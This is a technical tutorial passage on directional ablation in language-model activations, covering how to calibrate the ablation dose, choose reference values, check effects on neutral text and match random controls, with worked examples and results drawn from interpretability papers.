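# Ablating a direction in a language model's activations: calibrating the dose, checking neutral text and matching random controls

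## What ablating a direction is meant to show, and how it misleads

Directional ablation tests whether a language model uses a particular direction in its activations to produce a behaviour. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as intermediate results while processing text, and many concepts and behaviours seem to correspond to directions in the space of those lists. A researcher removes one such direction while the model runs and checks whether the behaviour of interest changes. A change suggests that the model was using the direction, but removing almost anything from a network may damage it in general, which could also change the behaviour. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using the direction, or the removal may have been too weak or too incomplete to matter.

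Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran into the first problem in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. The study looked for moral concepts in OLMo-2, a family of open-weight models from the research institute Ai2. It used the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgement, which include care and harm, and fairness and cheating. Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for each category. Removing one category's direction from the 7-billion-parameter model degraded its continuations of text about that category more than its continuations about the other five. Over 48 prompts, the gap between the two effects ranged from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14.

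That looks like evidence that the model uses the directions, but Reblitz-Richardson called it preliminary. The experiment had no control that removed a randomly drawn direction instead of the moral one, so removing any stable direction might produce the same result. The comparison with the other five categories gives some protection, but it only cancels out damage that falls equally on all six. Sentences about care probably have larger activations along a direction fitted to them than other sentences do, so removing that direction disturbs them more. A bigger disturbance may do more harm whether or not the model uses the direction.

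### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Current chat models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each reads it and adds its own output to it, and the vector that accumulates in this way is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out normalisation steps for simplicity:

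h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the token's initial embedding. Each layer adds its output to the sum, where it remains available to every later layer. Removing a direction at an early layer can therefore affect a lot of computation unrelated to the behaviour under study. Later layers can also add back what the researcher removed.

The residual stream has 2,048 numbers per token in the smallest OLMo-2 model that Reblitz-Richardson studied and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Nothing in the architecture singles out any axis of this space, so a concept may lie along any direction, mixing all the numbers at once. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such directions are effective units of representation. Adding a direction to the activation influences behaviour, and the extent of the activation along it approximately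 measures how strongly the concept is present. As Barez and colleagues describe the evidence, there is good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work like this, but many counterexamples to the strong version, in which all of them do.

A direction is a unit vector v. The coefficient of an activation h along v is the dot product h·v, measured from a stated reference value c. Ablation removes all or part of this coefficient and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The target direction is the one whose role a researcher wants to test.

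One of two common ways to find a target direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and predicts from the total whether the concept is present. The weights form a vector, and scaling it to length one gives a candidate direction. For each moral category, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones, averaging the activations over each sentence. With only 64 examples for 2,048 weights, many different weight vectors could separate the moral sentences from the neutral ones perfectly, so Reblitz-Richardson refitted each probe on 200 resampled versions of the data to see whether the direction changed. In the smaller model, the direction was reasonably stable from layer 6 upwards and less stable below.

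The other way is to take the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average activation of examples with it. This needs no training. The two methods can give different directions. On the moral data, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. "The care direction" therefore refers to one particular estimate, and an ablation result is about the vector the researcher removed.

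### Reading a direction, adding it and depending on it

Researchers may want to claim that a concept can be read from a direction, that adding the direction to the activations produces a behaviour (sufficiency), or that the behaviour depends on the direction (necessity). Ablation tests necessity. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested all three claims for one behaviour in one model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and its results show how different the three kinds of evidence are.

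The behaviour was asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Llama did this for 42 of 100 requests that mildly conflict with commonly trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. A probe on the residual stream just before the response began predicted whether Llama would ask for clarification with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Some of that accuracy came from the prompts alone. The same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama, which had never produced the responses in question, still reached 0.72, presumably because any competent model's activations reflect whether a request is ambiguous.

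To test sufficiency, Jalal-Kamali took the difference-of-means direction at layer 40 and added multiples of it during generation on 50 test prompts. The unaltered model asked for clarification on 40% of them. Increasingly large positive multiples raised this to 50, 60 and 86%, and negative multiples cut it to 16, 4 and 0%. This steady change is good evidence that the direction can control the behaviour. However, the largest additions were about as long as the typical activation, so the extreme rates come from a model in a rather unusual state. Adding a direction to an otherwise intact model is also a looser test than Barez and colleagues' definition of sufficiency, which requires the behaviour to occur when only the component in question is active. It cannot establish necessity either, because a large addition may trigger the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

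The same survey counts a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers and ran the experiment twice, fitting the direction on one half of the prompts and testing it on the other. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in the first run and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the second. The behaviour did not disappear, so the direction fails the strict condition, but the data support the weaker conclusion that most of the behaviour depended on it. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so the control did have an effect. Both directions had length one, but the two removals may still differ in size, because an activation may extend much further along one direction than along another.

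In this model the three claims roughly agreed, but they often don't. The reason for doing ablations is that a probe can read information from a direction the model doesn't depend on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions. Their accuracy doesn't show which of those directions, if any, the model uses. Fabien reported an example from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in a forum post for the auditing organisation SaferAI. A probe trained to tell sentences about women from sentences about men found a direction, but swapping the activations' components along that direction between two such sentences did a poor job of swapping the model's predictions.

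Choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone can mislead, because accuracy can be high where the activations don't affect the output and low where they do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the positions showing objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer.

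### History of the method

Ablating directions is older than chat models. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used it on image classifiers. They defined a single direction as the activation of one unit or of a linear combination of units, and ablated individual units by clamping their activity to a fixed value. Much earlier work had focused on units that respond selectively to one class of image, assuming that such units matter. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by ablating it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Clamping a unit to its average activity also did more damage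 than clamping it to zero, an early sign that results depend on the replacement value.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues applied the idea to language models by erasing a linguistic property from the representation and measuring how the model's word predictions changed. Directional ablation became popular in work on chat models after Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal behaviour depends on one direction.

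### Two ambiguous results

If removing a direction makes a model's clarifying questions disappear, the model may have needed that direction to ask them. But the questions would also disappear if the removal left the model unable to write coherent English. Less severe damage is harder to notice. The direction may overlap with something the model needs for every kind of text, or the altered activations may be unlike anything the later layers received during training, and the behaviour the researcher is counting may happen to be the first to fail. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) puts this as a sceptical reviewer's question: would projecting out any direction have caused the same loss?

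*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared several ways of erasing a property from a language model. One of them, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly fits a linear probe for the property and removes the probe's direction, until no linear probe can find the property. In two of three cases, random removals hurt performance on the model's main task more than this targeted erasure did. A drop in performance after the targeted erasure would therefore be weak evidence that the model needed the property, which only the random removals could reveal. The two more precise erasure methods in the study did not have this problem, so it is not inherent in erasure.

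If ablation instead has no effect, the model may not use the direction, or the researcher may have removed too little. The same information may have survived elsewhere, or the activations may have had only a small component along the direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) documents both problems. New probes trained on ablated activations recovered the original accuracy, and one near-zero effect came from a direction that carried no more variance than a random one.

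*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the directions probes had found in the residual stream made almost no difference to behaviour, while removing the same small number of random directions had a much larger effect. But removing the corresponding components from the queries and keys, the vectors an attention module uses to compute which positions to attend to, sharply reduced attention to the relevant bracket. The small effect in the residual stream therefore did not show that the model did not use the directions.

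### Which safeguard answers which ambiguity

The dose mainly concerns the second ambiguity. It is the fraction α of the coefficient that the researcher removes, always reported with the size of the resulting change to the activation. A null result at a tiny dose means little. The same setting can also produce different doses. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that replacing a component's activation with its average amounted to a different dose on each pair of prompts.

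If an ablation makes the model markedly worse at predicting neutral text, meaning ordinary text in which the behaviour is not at issue, it is doing general damage. Fabien ran a similar small-scale check, testing whether removing a gender direction also disturbed the model's handling of politics and simple facts. A stronger removal makes a null result more informative but general damage more likely, so a researcher has to look for a strength that makes a null result informative without damaging the model generally, and such a strength may not exist.

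Normal behaviour on neutral text does not fully resolve the first ambiguity, because ablation may leave ordinary prose intact and still disrupt the model on the prompts that elicit the behaviour. Ablating a random direction tests for this by disturbing the model on those same prompts. The control is more useful the more closely its disturbance matches that of the original ablation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which adds directions instead of removing them, uses controls of equal length to rule out the size of the change as the whole explanation. It also uses a stricter test, with controls that disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the direction being tested. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) replaces the random direction with one that had failed its validation tests, on the reasoning that any effect from removing it would point to generic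 disturbance.

Calibrating the dose, checking neutral text and matching random controls can't detect information that survives in another direction. Detecting it requires a refit check, which means training a new probe on the ablated activations. All of these practices appear in published work, but the combination has no settled name and is based on reasoning rather than an established protocol.

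## Writing the ablation and measuring its dose

One formula covers most ways of ablating a direction:

h' = h − α(h·v − c)v

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one token position, h' is the vector that replaces it, v is the target direction and α is the dose. The reference value c is the level of h·v at which the direction counts as absent, so the coefficient is h·v − c.

Taking the dot product of both sides with v shows what remains. Since v·v = 1,

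h'·v − c = (1 − α)(h·v − c)

At α = 0 the activations are unchanged. At α = 1 every token's activation has a component of exactly c along v, so the direction no longer distinguishes tokens.

The size of the edit is the length of h' − h, which is |α(h·v − c)| because v has length one. It depends on the coefficient, which varies from token to token, so α alone doesn't determine it. A token whose coefficient is already zero doesn't change, even at α = 1. Over a set of tokens whose coefficients have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square size is α√(μ² + σ²).

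An invented example shows how much the choice of c matters. Suppose a model's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and activations typically lie 64 from the average activation on neutral text. On neutral text, h·v has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. On prompts that elicit the behaviour, it has mean 32, which is 12 above the neutral mean, and standard deviation 5. If c is the neutral mean, full ablation has size √(0² + 4²) = 4 on neutral text and √(12² + 5²) = 13 on behaviour prompts. If c is zero, the size on neutral text is √(20² + 4²), or about 20.4.

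| Invented example | Neutral text | Behaviour prompts |
|---|---|---|
| To the neutral mean, α = 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| To the neutral mean, α = 1 | 4 | 13 |
| To zero, α = 0.5 | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| To zero, α = 1 | 20.4 | 32.4 |

Moving the coefficient halfway to the neutral mean on behaviour prompts is a bigger change than moving it all the way there on neutral text. Setting the coefficient to zero instead makes the change on neutral text five times as large. "We ablated the direction fully" could describe an edit of size 4 or of size 32, so a researcher should report α with the reference value and the size of the edit on each kind of text.

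It also helps to report the size relative to the model's own activations. A size of 13 is about 20% of the typical distance of 64. The size can also be given in standard deviations of the coefficient on reference text, as *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) does, using the same direction, mean and scale for all the conditions it compares. On that scale, the average behaviour prompt in the example is three standard deviations above neutral text. Even a full ablation may change the activation as a whole only slightly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), directions that separate true statements from false ones captured 7.5% of the variance in activations on average, and only 1% on one task.

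### Choosing the reference value

Activations do not scatter around zero, which makes zero a questionable reference even though it removes the whole component along v. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe an activation as the sum of a vector for the behaviour, a bias vector that all activations share, and noise. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and listed the words that each average most resembled. All three lists contained the same five words, among them "enormous" and "unthinkable", because the shared part was large enough to hide the differences between genres. After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy list had "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list had "victorious". *Representations of Text and Images Align From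 Layer One* (2026) reports the same problem with single words, whose activations all look alike until one subtracts an average over many words.

Part of this shared mean may come from the activation functions that neurons apply to their inputs. Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, point out that most common activation functions give mainly positive outputs. In their test network at the start of training, the average output was 0.23 for ReLU and 0.115 for GELU. An MLP multiplies these outputs by fixed weights and adds the result to the residual stream, so a steady average output should add a steady vector.

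Massive activations are another likely source. These are extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions of the residual stream on a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that these activations produce nearly constant vectors that persist across layers and work like extra parameters of the model. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), which draws on earlier work, setting just the largest few to zero makes a model collapse.

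A model can depend on a constant that carries no information about the text. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the example of a direction along which every activation has a large positive component that hardly varies. Later layers may rely on that component as a fixed offset. Setting it to zero would then raise the loss considerably and make the direction look important, even though setting it to a typical constant would do little harm. Their experiments therefore replace the component along a direction with its mean, which is the formula above with α = 1 and c equal to the mean of h·v. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, measured the shared mean in the last layer of several chat models and found that setting the component along a direction to zero alters ordinary text more when the direction overlaps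 with that mean.

If h·v has mean m and standard deviation σ on neutral text, a full ablation to the value c has a mean squared size of σ² + (m − c)². The first term is the variation between tokens, the only part that can carry information about the text. The second is the offset, which moves every token by the same amount and vanishes at c = m. In the invented example, ablation to zero has a mean squared size of 416 on neutral text, and 400 of that is the offset. The choice of c also affects how selective the edit is. Ablation to the mean is more than three times as large on behaviour prompts as on neutral text, but ablation to zero is only 1.6 times as large.

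Choosing the mean gives the smallest edit on neutral text, but not necessarily the least harmful one. Morcos and colleagues found that mean-clamping did more damage than zeroing in image classifiers. That result may not carry over to fitted directions in language models, but it is a reason to measure neutral-text loss with both the mean and zero as the reference. Evidence from language models favors the mean. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) and found that setting a head's output to zero changed the length of the residual-stream vector more than other replacements did. Removing one last-layer head could shorten the vector by around 5%. Each module rescales the vector to a standard length before using it, so shortening the vector magnifies everything left in it,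 including parts the researcher never meant to change.

### Learning the constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed learning the replacement value. They argue that a replacement can hurt a model in two ways. It deletes whatever the original value conveyed about the input, and it may also convey something false, so that the model treats the text as a different text or as something unlike any text it has seen. They call the second effect spoofing. To keep it small, their method looks for the constant that leaves the altered model's predictions closest to the original's:

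c* = the value of c that minimises the average loss between the altered and original predictions

The search starts at the mean and uses gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. For instance, the expected loss of a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the losses for the constants that could be drawn, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

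Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss under the learned constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Most of the damage under zero and mean ablation came from the inserted value rather than the lost information.

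With a single direction, the method learns only one number, so it takes little compute. But fitting this constant on the wrong text can invalidate a test of necessity. Suppose that in the invented example the behaviour occurs whenever the coefficient is around 12. If the researcher learns the constant on behaviour prompts, it will probably settle near 12, because that value best preserves the model's original predictions. The edit then removes all variation along v, but the behaviour continues. Taking the mean over behaviour prompts alone has the same flaw. For this kind of test, the reference should come from text unrelated to the behaviour, and the neutral-text mean is the simplest choice.

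A single mean for all tokens may be too crude if the average coefficient changes with position in the text. Taking a separate mean at each position causes a problem when prompts differ in length, as Li and Janson's did. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own activation and reveals which prompt it was. They solved this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

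### A signed dose axis

Zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in an activation from another prompt all set a coefficient to some value. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu put them on a single scale. They studied true-or-false judgements in four chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), using pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answer words. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of this gap, and they set the activations of these core neurons to chosen values.

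Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a' its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a')/2 and the contrast is Δ = a' − a. Setting the neuron to a value u then gives the dose

λ = 2(m − u)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer pushes the model toward either answer, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation.

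Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which is 0 only if the midpoint is zero. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 5 on the false one, zero ablation gives a dose of +4 on the true statement and −4 on the false one. It exaggerates the original signal in the first case and reverses it four times as strongly as a swap would in the second, and most people wouldn't call either of these removing the signal.

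Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the reference set has as many true statements as false ones. The dose for an individual pair can be far from 0, with a largest absolute value of 5.1, because the formula divides by the contrast and some contrasts are small. Copying the activation from a randomly chosen statement is even more erratic. If that statement has the same truth value, the dose is near +1 and almost nothing changes; otherwise it is near −1, a full swap.

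Ahmad and colleagues then asked how components in later layers respond as the dose changes. They looked at 81 directions, here meaning the fixed vectors that single neurons or parts of attention heads and MLPs add to the residual stream. They had picked these because the vectors promote or suppress words related to truth. To measure a component's contribution to the answer, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, inside the same altered model, and recorded how far the answer gap fell. Within the range from −1 to +1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

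contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core neurons carry no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution follows that signal. For 68 of the 81, γ was reliably different from zero.

They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, which the fits had not used. The lines predicted these results well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, where 1 would be perfect. The predictions needed separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With one shared value, the prediction for Mistral was worse than simply predicting the average. Some individual lines also fit poorly, including two of the 68 that had an R² below 0.1 in the simpler fit. "Linear" fairly describes the group and its strongest members, but not every component. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off.

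### Components that seem to compensate

The linear law may explain why, when researchers remove a component, later components often seem to make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda had studied this self-repair systematically and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Of the 68 components with a reliable slope, 52 had a negative one, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes and passed the signal on. The most prominent counterweight in Gemma worked against the correct answer in the unaltered model, contributing −2.1 to a total gap of 9.5. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the core signal, this opposition shrank and turned into support, reaching +3.9 at the strongest dose. On their account, the component was already opposing the signal before the ablation, which removes what it was opposing rather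 than triggering a new response to the damage.

Two further results support this reading. Components tended to have larger slopes when their input weights aligned more closely with what the core neuron adds to the residual stream (a rank correlation of 0.73), which suggests that the coupling already exists in the trained weights. Rescaling of the residual stream accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the components examined. That figure is for swaps. Deleting a component shortens the vector, which a swap need not do, so rescaling may matter more for deletions.

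Separate experiments on GPT-2 small also show that compensation grows gradually. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scales down the output of a set of attention heads by a fraction α, in steps of a quarter. Removing a known backup head lowered the model's answer margin by 0.047 points when the main heads were intact. The drop grew to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as α rose to 1. These increases are almost equal, as a linear law would predict, and random heads showed no such rise. Ablating a direction should trigger the same kind of compensation, which can make a real dependence on that direction look smaller than it is.

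The evidence for the law is still narrow, since it comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer. The large share of counterweights may reflect how Ahmad and colleagues chose the components. They also acknowledge that some components may become active only after an ablation.

λ should not be confused with α. If c happens to be the midpoint m, then α = 1 − λ, so full removal is λ = 0 and a swap would require α = 2. With any other reference value the conversion differs from pair to pair. The two also act on different things. Ahmad and colleagues set single neurons, each of which makes one contribution to the residual stream among many, whereas ablating a fitted concept direction removes what all components have added along it. Their results don't test whether later components respond linearly to that. The practical lesson carries over, though: a researcher who picks a method and never looks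 at the coefficients has left the dose to the data.

### Where to apply the edit

The formula can apply at one layer or many. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the usual convention as removing the direction at all layers and all token positions. Jalal-Kamali followed this convention because later layers can write the component back after an edit at one layer. Belrose and colleagues edited one layer at a time, at all token positions.

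Editing one layer tests whether the rest of the model depends on the information along the direction at that point, but later layers can restore that information. Editing every layer prevents this restoration, but it also removes the direction from early layers, where it may represent something else, so it is more likely to do general damage. Each edited layer needs its own reference value c because the average of h·v changes with depth. Holding layer 5 to the average from layer 40 would bring back the offset that the mean reference was supposed to avoid.

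Repeated edits accumulate. Let d_ℓ be the coefficient that remains after the edit at layer ℓ, and w_ℓ the amount that layer ℓ adds along v beyond what it adds on average to neutral text. Then

d_ℓ = (1 − α)(d_(ℓ−1) + w_ℓ)

If the layers add nothing new, n edits leave a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the coefficient. In the invented example, a "half" ablation reduces the average coefficient on behaviour prompts from 12 to 6 at the first edited layer, then to 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so five edits remove 97% of it. With edits at dozens of layers, even quite small values of α therefore remove nearly all of the coefficient, and someone varying α may mistake this for a sign that the behaviour is very sensitive to the direction. Recording the size of the edit at each layer during the altered run helps avoid this mistake, since the original run's coefficients no longer apply after the first edit.

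An ablation meant to test whether a direction is necessary normally has to cover every token in the prompt and, when the model generates text, each new token as well. Jorgensen and colleagues added their vectors only at the final token, which is enough to inject a signal but not to remove one, because the information remains at the other positions and attention can copy it from there.

The first token may need separate treatment, because massive activations often occur there. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single axis held 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations over all tokens, but only 4% without the first position. In a text of 100 tokens, if the first has a coefficient of 100 and the rest have a root mean square of 4, the overall root mean square is 10.8. One token would then account for most of the reported dose, and editing it might break the model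 for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. The first position should therefore be left out of the averages, and probably out of the edit. This doesn't always solve the problem. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the same exclusion only reduced the share from 92% to 88%, so it is worth checking how the coefficients vary across positions in each model.

A researcher can also edit the weights instead of the activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* shows algebraically that removing v from every matrix that writes to the residual stream is equivalent to setting the component along v to zero after every write. This fixes α at 1 and c at 0 for all layers and tokens. A runtime edit suits calibration better because α, c, and the choice of layers and tokens remain adjustable.

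### Checking that the edit works

Running the complete edit with α = 0 is a useful check before looking at behaviour. The output should match the original model's, up to rounding. If it doesn't, something in the code other than the ablation is changing the model, perhaps a conversion to a different number format. Activations before the first edited layer should also be identical at every α, since an edit can't affect what the model computed earlier. Ahmad and colleagues checked this for 16 components that could not read the core neurons' output and found a change of exactly zero.

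The next step is to check that the coefficient falls. Immediately after the edit, h'·v − c should equal (1 − α)(h·v − c) at each edited token. A common mistake is forgetting to scale v to length one. If v has length 1.5 and c is zero, an edit with α = 1 subtracts 2.25 times the component, which reverses its sign instead of removing it. The same measurement also detects edits made at the wrong layer, or at prompt tokens but not generated ones.

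Jalal-Kamali's ablation also passed a cruder test. Every response under the fitted direction differed from the unablated model's response to the same prompt, so the edit clearly reached the output. Identical responses throughout would have suggested that the edit was not running or was too small to matter.

An edit at a single layer also requires measuring the coefficient a few layers later. If it has returned to most of its original value, later layers have rewritten the component, so most of the remaining layers ran with the direction largely intact even though the dose at the edited layer was α.

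## Checking on neutral text that the dose does no general harm

An ablation can run exactly as intended and still be strong enough to damage the model. To find out how strong it can safely be, a researcher can measure its effect on neutral text before looking at the behaviour:

1. Choose neutral text and divide the documents at random into two halves.
2. Fix a harmlessness margin, the largest rise in neutral-text loss that still counts as no general harm.
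3. Run the ablation on the first half at several doses, for example α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
4. Select the largest dose that stays within the margin.
5. Test that dose on the second half.
6. Run the ablation on the prompts that elicit the behaviour.

The behaviour is measured last because a researcher who has already seen it may choose the dose that gives the most striking result. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, compared ways of making chat models refuse fewer harmless requests. They chose the strength that best raised compliance with alarming-sounding but harmless requests relative to compliance with harmful ones. Choosing the dose by its effect makes sense when the goal is a more useful chat model, but in a test of whether the behaviour depends on the direction, it would favour a positive result.

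When a researcher tries several doses on the first half of the text, the largest one to pass may have passed only because that half happened to be easy, so the researcher tests it again on the second half. If it fails there, the researcher needs new text to test a lower dose, because after several tries on the same documents, a dose could again pass by chance.

Harm may also rise abruptly. *PIVOT* (2026), which steers language-model tutors by adding vectors to their activations, tested a range of strengths on two sets of prompts. On both sets, fluency and relevance stayed high at small and moderate strengths and then dropped sharply, so closely spaced doses are useful near the limit. Some effects also don't grow steadily with strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified transformer that the probabilities of most tokens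 rise to a peak and then fall as more of a concept vector is added, and that the peak comes at a different strength in each context. Although their theorem concerns addition rather than ablation, it is a reason to stop at the first dose that fails. If 0.25 passes, 0.5 fails and 0.75 passes, the researcher should select 0.25.

### Choosing the text

Neutral text should resemble the text in the main experiment in everything except the behaviour. Encyclopaedia articles are a convenient choice, and Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used 200 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. But a chat model's activations may be quite different when it replies to a user than when it processes an encyclopaedia article. If the behaviour occurs in chat, the neutral text should include harmless requests and replies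 in the model's chat format. If the researcher wants to claim that the ablation is harmless for code or other languages, the neutral text should include those too. Results for each kind of text should be reported separately, because an average over mostly unaffected prose can hide severe damage on a small amount of code.

Testing for general harm on text where the behaviour occurs can give misleading results. Goyal and Daumé measured fluency on replies to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, because a refusal can get a high fluency score. If they had used requests that models often refuse, a change in the number of refusals would have looked like a change in fluency.

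The text used to compute the reference value c should also be separate from the text used for the check. The mean of a sample fits that sample slightly better than it fits new text, so the edit would be slightly smaller on the sample than on new text. This hardly matters with thousands of tokens, but it is easy to avoid. Dang and Ngo computed their reference value on 256 harmless prompts, and when they drew new sets of 256, they left out the prompts reserved for evaluation.

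### What each measure of harm can miss

Next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The rise in loss per token is the altered model's average loss minus the original model's. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a rise of 0.02 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.02, or about 1.02. This ratio contains the same information as the rise in loss, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the loss instead because it is easier to interpret as the strength of an intervention grows.

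A small rise in loss can conceal large changes in both directions, because better predictions for some tokens offset worse predictions for others. KL divergence avoids this. If p(x) is the original model's probability for token x and q(x) is the altered model's, then at each position

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. KL is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel. If the original model generated the text by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected rise in loss equals the average KL. On text by people the two can differ, and the loss may even fall. A high KL doesn't necessarily mean harm, though. An edit that makes a model prefer "big" to "large" will raise it.

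Averaging hides rare failures under either measure. A mean KL of 0.01 could come from a KL of 0.01 on every token, which hardly anyone would notice, or from a KL of 1.0 on 1% of tokens and no change on the rest. If the original model was certain of the next token, a KL of 1.0 means the altered model gives that token a probability of only 37%. In the second case, a 500-token reply would have about five tokens with a KL of 1.0, and one wrong word or digit can spoil the rest of an answer. A researcher should therefore also report the share of tokens above a fixed KL and read the documents with the worst results.

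The share of changed top tokens is the fraction of positions at which the altered model's most probable token differs from the original's. It is easy to understand and takes little compute. Dang and Ngo predicted from stored activations whether an edit would change the first token of a reply, without generating any text. However, this measure counts a switch between two nearly tied synonyms as a change, and it doesn't register a fall from 95% to 55% in a token's probability if that token is still the most probable.

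All these measures can be computed on fixed text, where the model is given the correct preceding words at every position. When it writes freely, it continues from its own mistakes, so free generation can reveal repetition, rambling and replies that never end. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method of steering toward compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. Perplexity on the model's own output is a poor way to detect such failures, because a sentence repeated twenty times is very predictable and so has low perplexity. Counting repeated phrases and unfinished replies works better. So does reading a sample, especially since automated judges can misread degenerate text.

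Capability tests show whether a model can still do useful work, but they are not very sensitive to damage. MMLU, a common one, consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. In one of Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, disturbances that raised perplexity by 22 or 23% lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1.2 to 1.4 points, or about four of the 300 questions they used.

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if new errors and new correct answers cancel out. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined models whose weights had been stored at lower precision to save memory. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy on 1,000 school mathematics problems, yet one was right and the other wrong on 17.66% of them. Of 1,707 comparisons from public records, 145 showed exactly equal accuracy, but in 128 of those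 the models got different questions right. The scoring method can affect accuracy even more than the model does. Changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from an uncompressed model's output raised its measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. An ablation that only changes how a model formats its answers could therefore look like a loss of ability.

These cancellations determine how many questions a test needs. If a proportion p of the answers change between right and wrong, and there is no true difference in accuracy, then showing that two models are within m of each other takes about

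n = 6.2 p/m²

questions for an 80% chance of success. For MMLU, Singh found that p was typically 0.14 under compression, which gives 2,164 questions for a margin of two points and 8,656 for one point. By the same formula, 300 questions support a margin of only about five points. Ablation may change more or fewer answers than compression does, but a few hundred questions can rule out only fairly serious damage.

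### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

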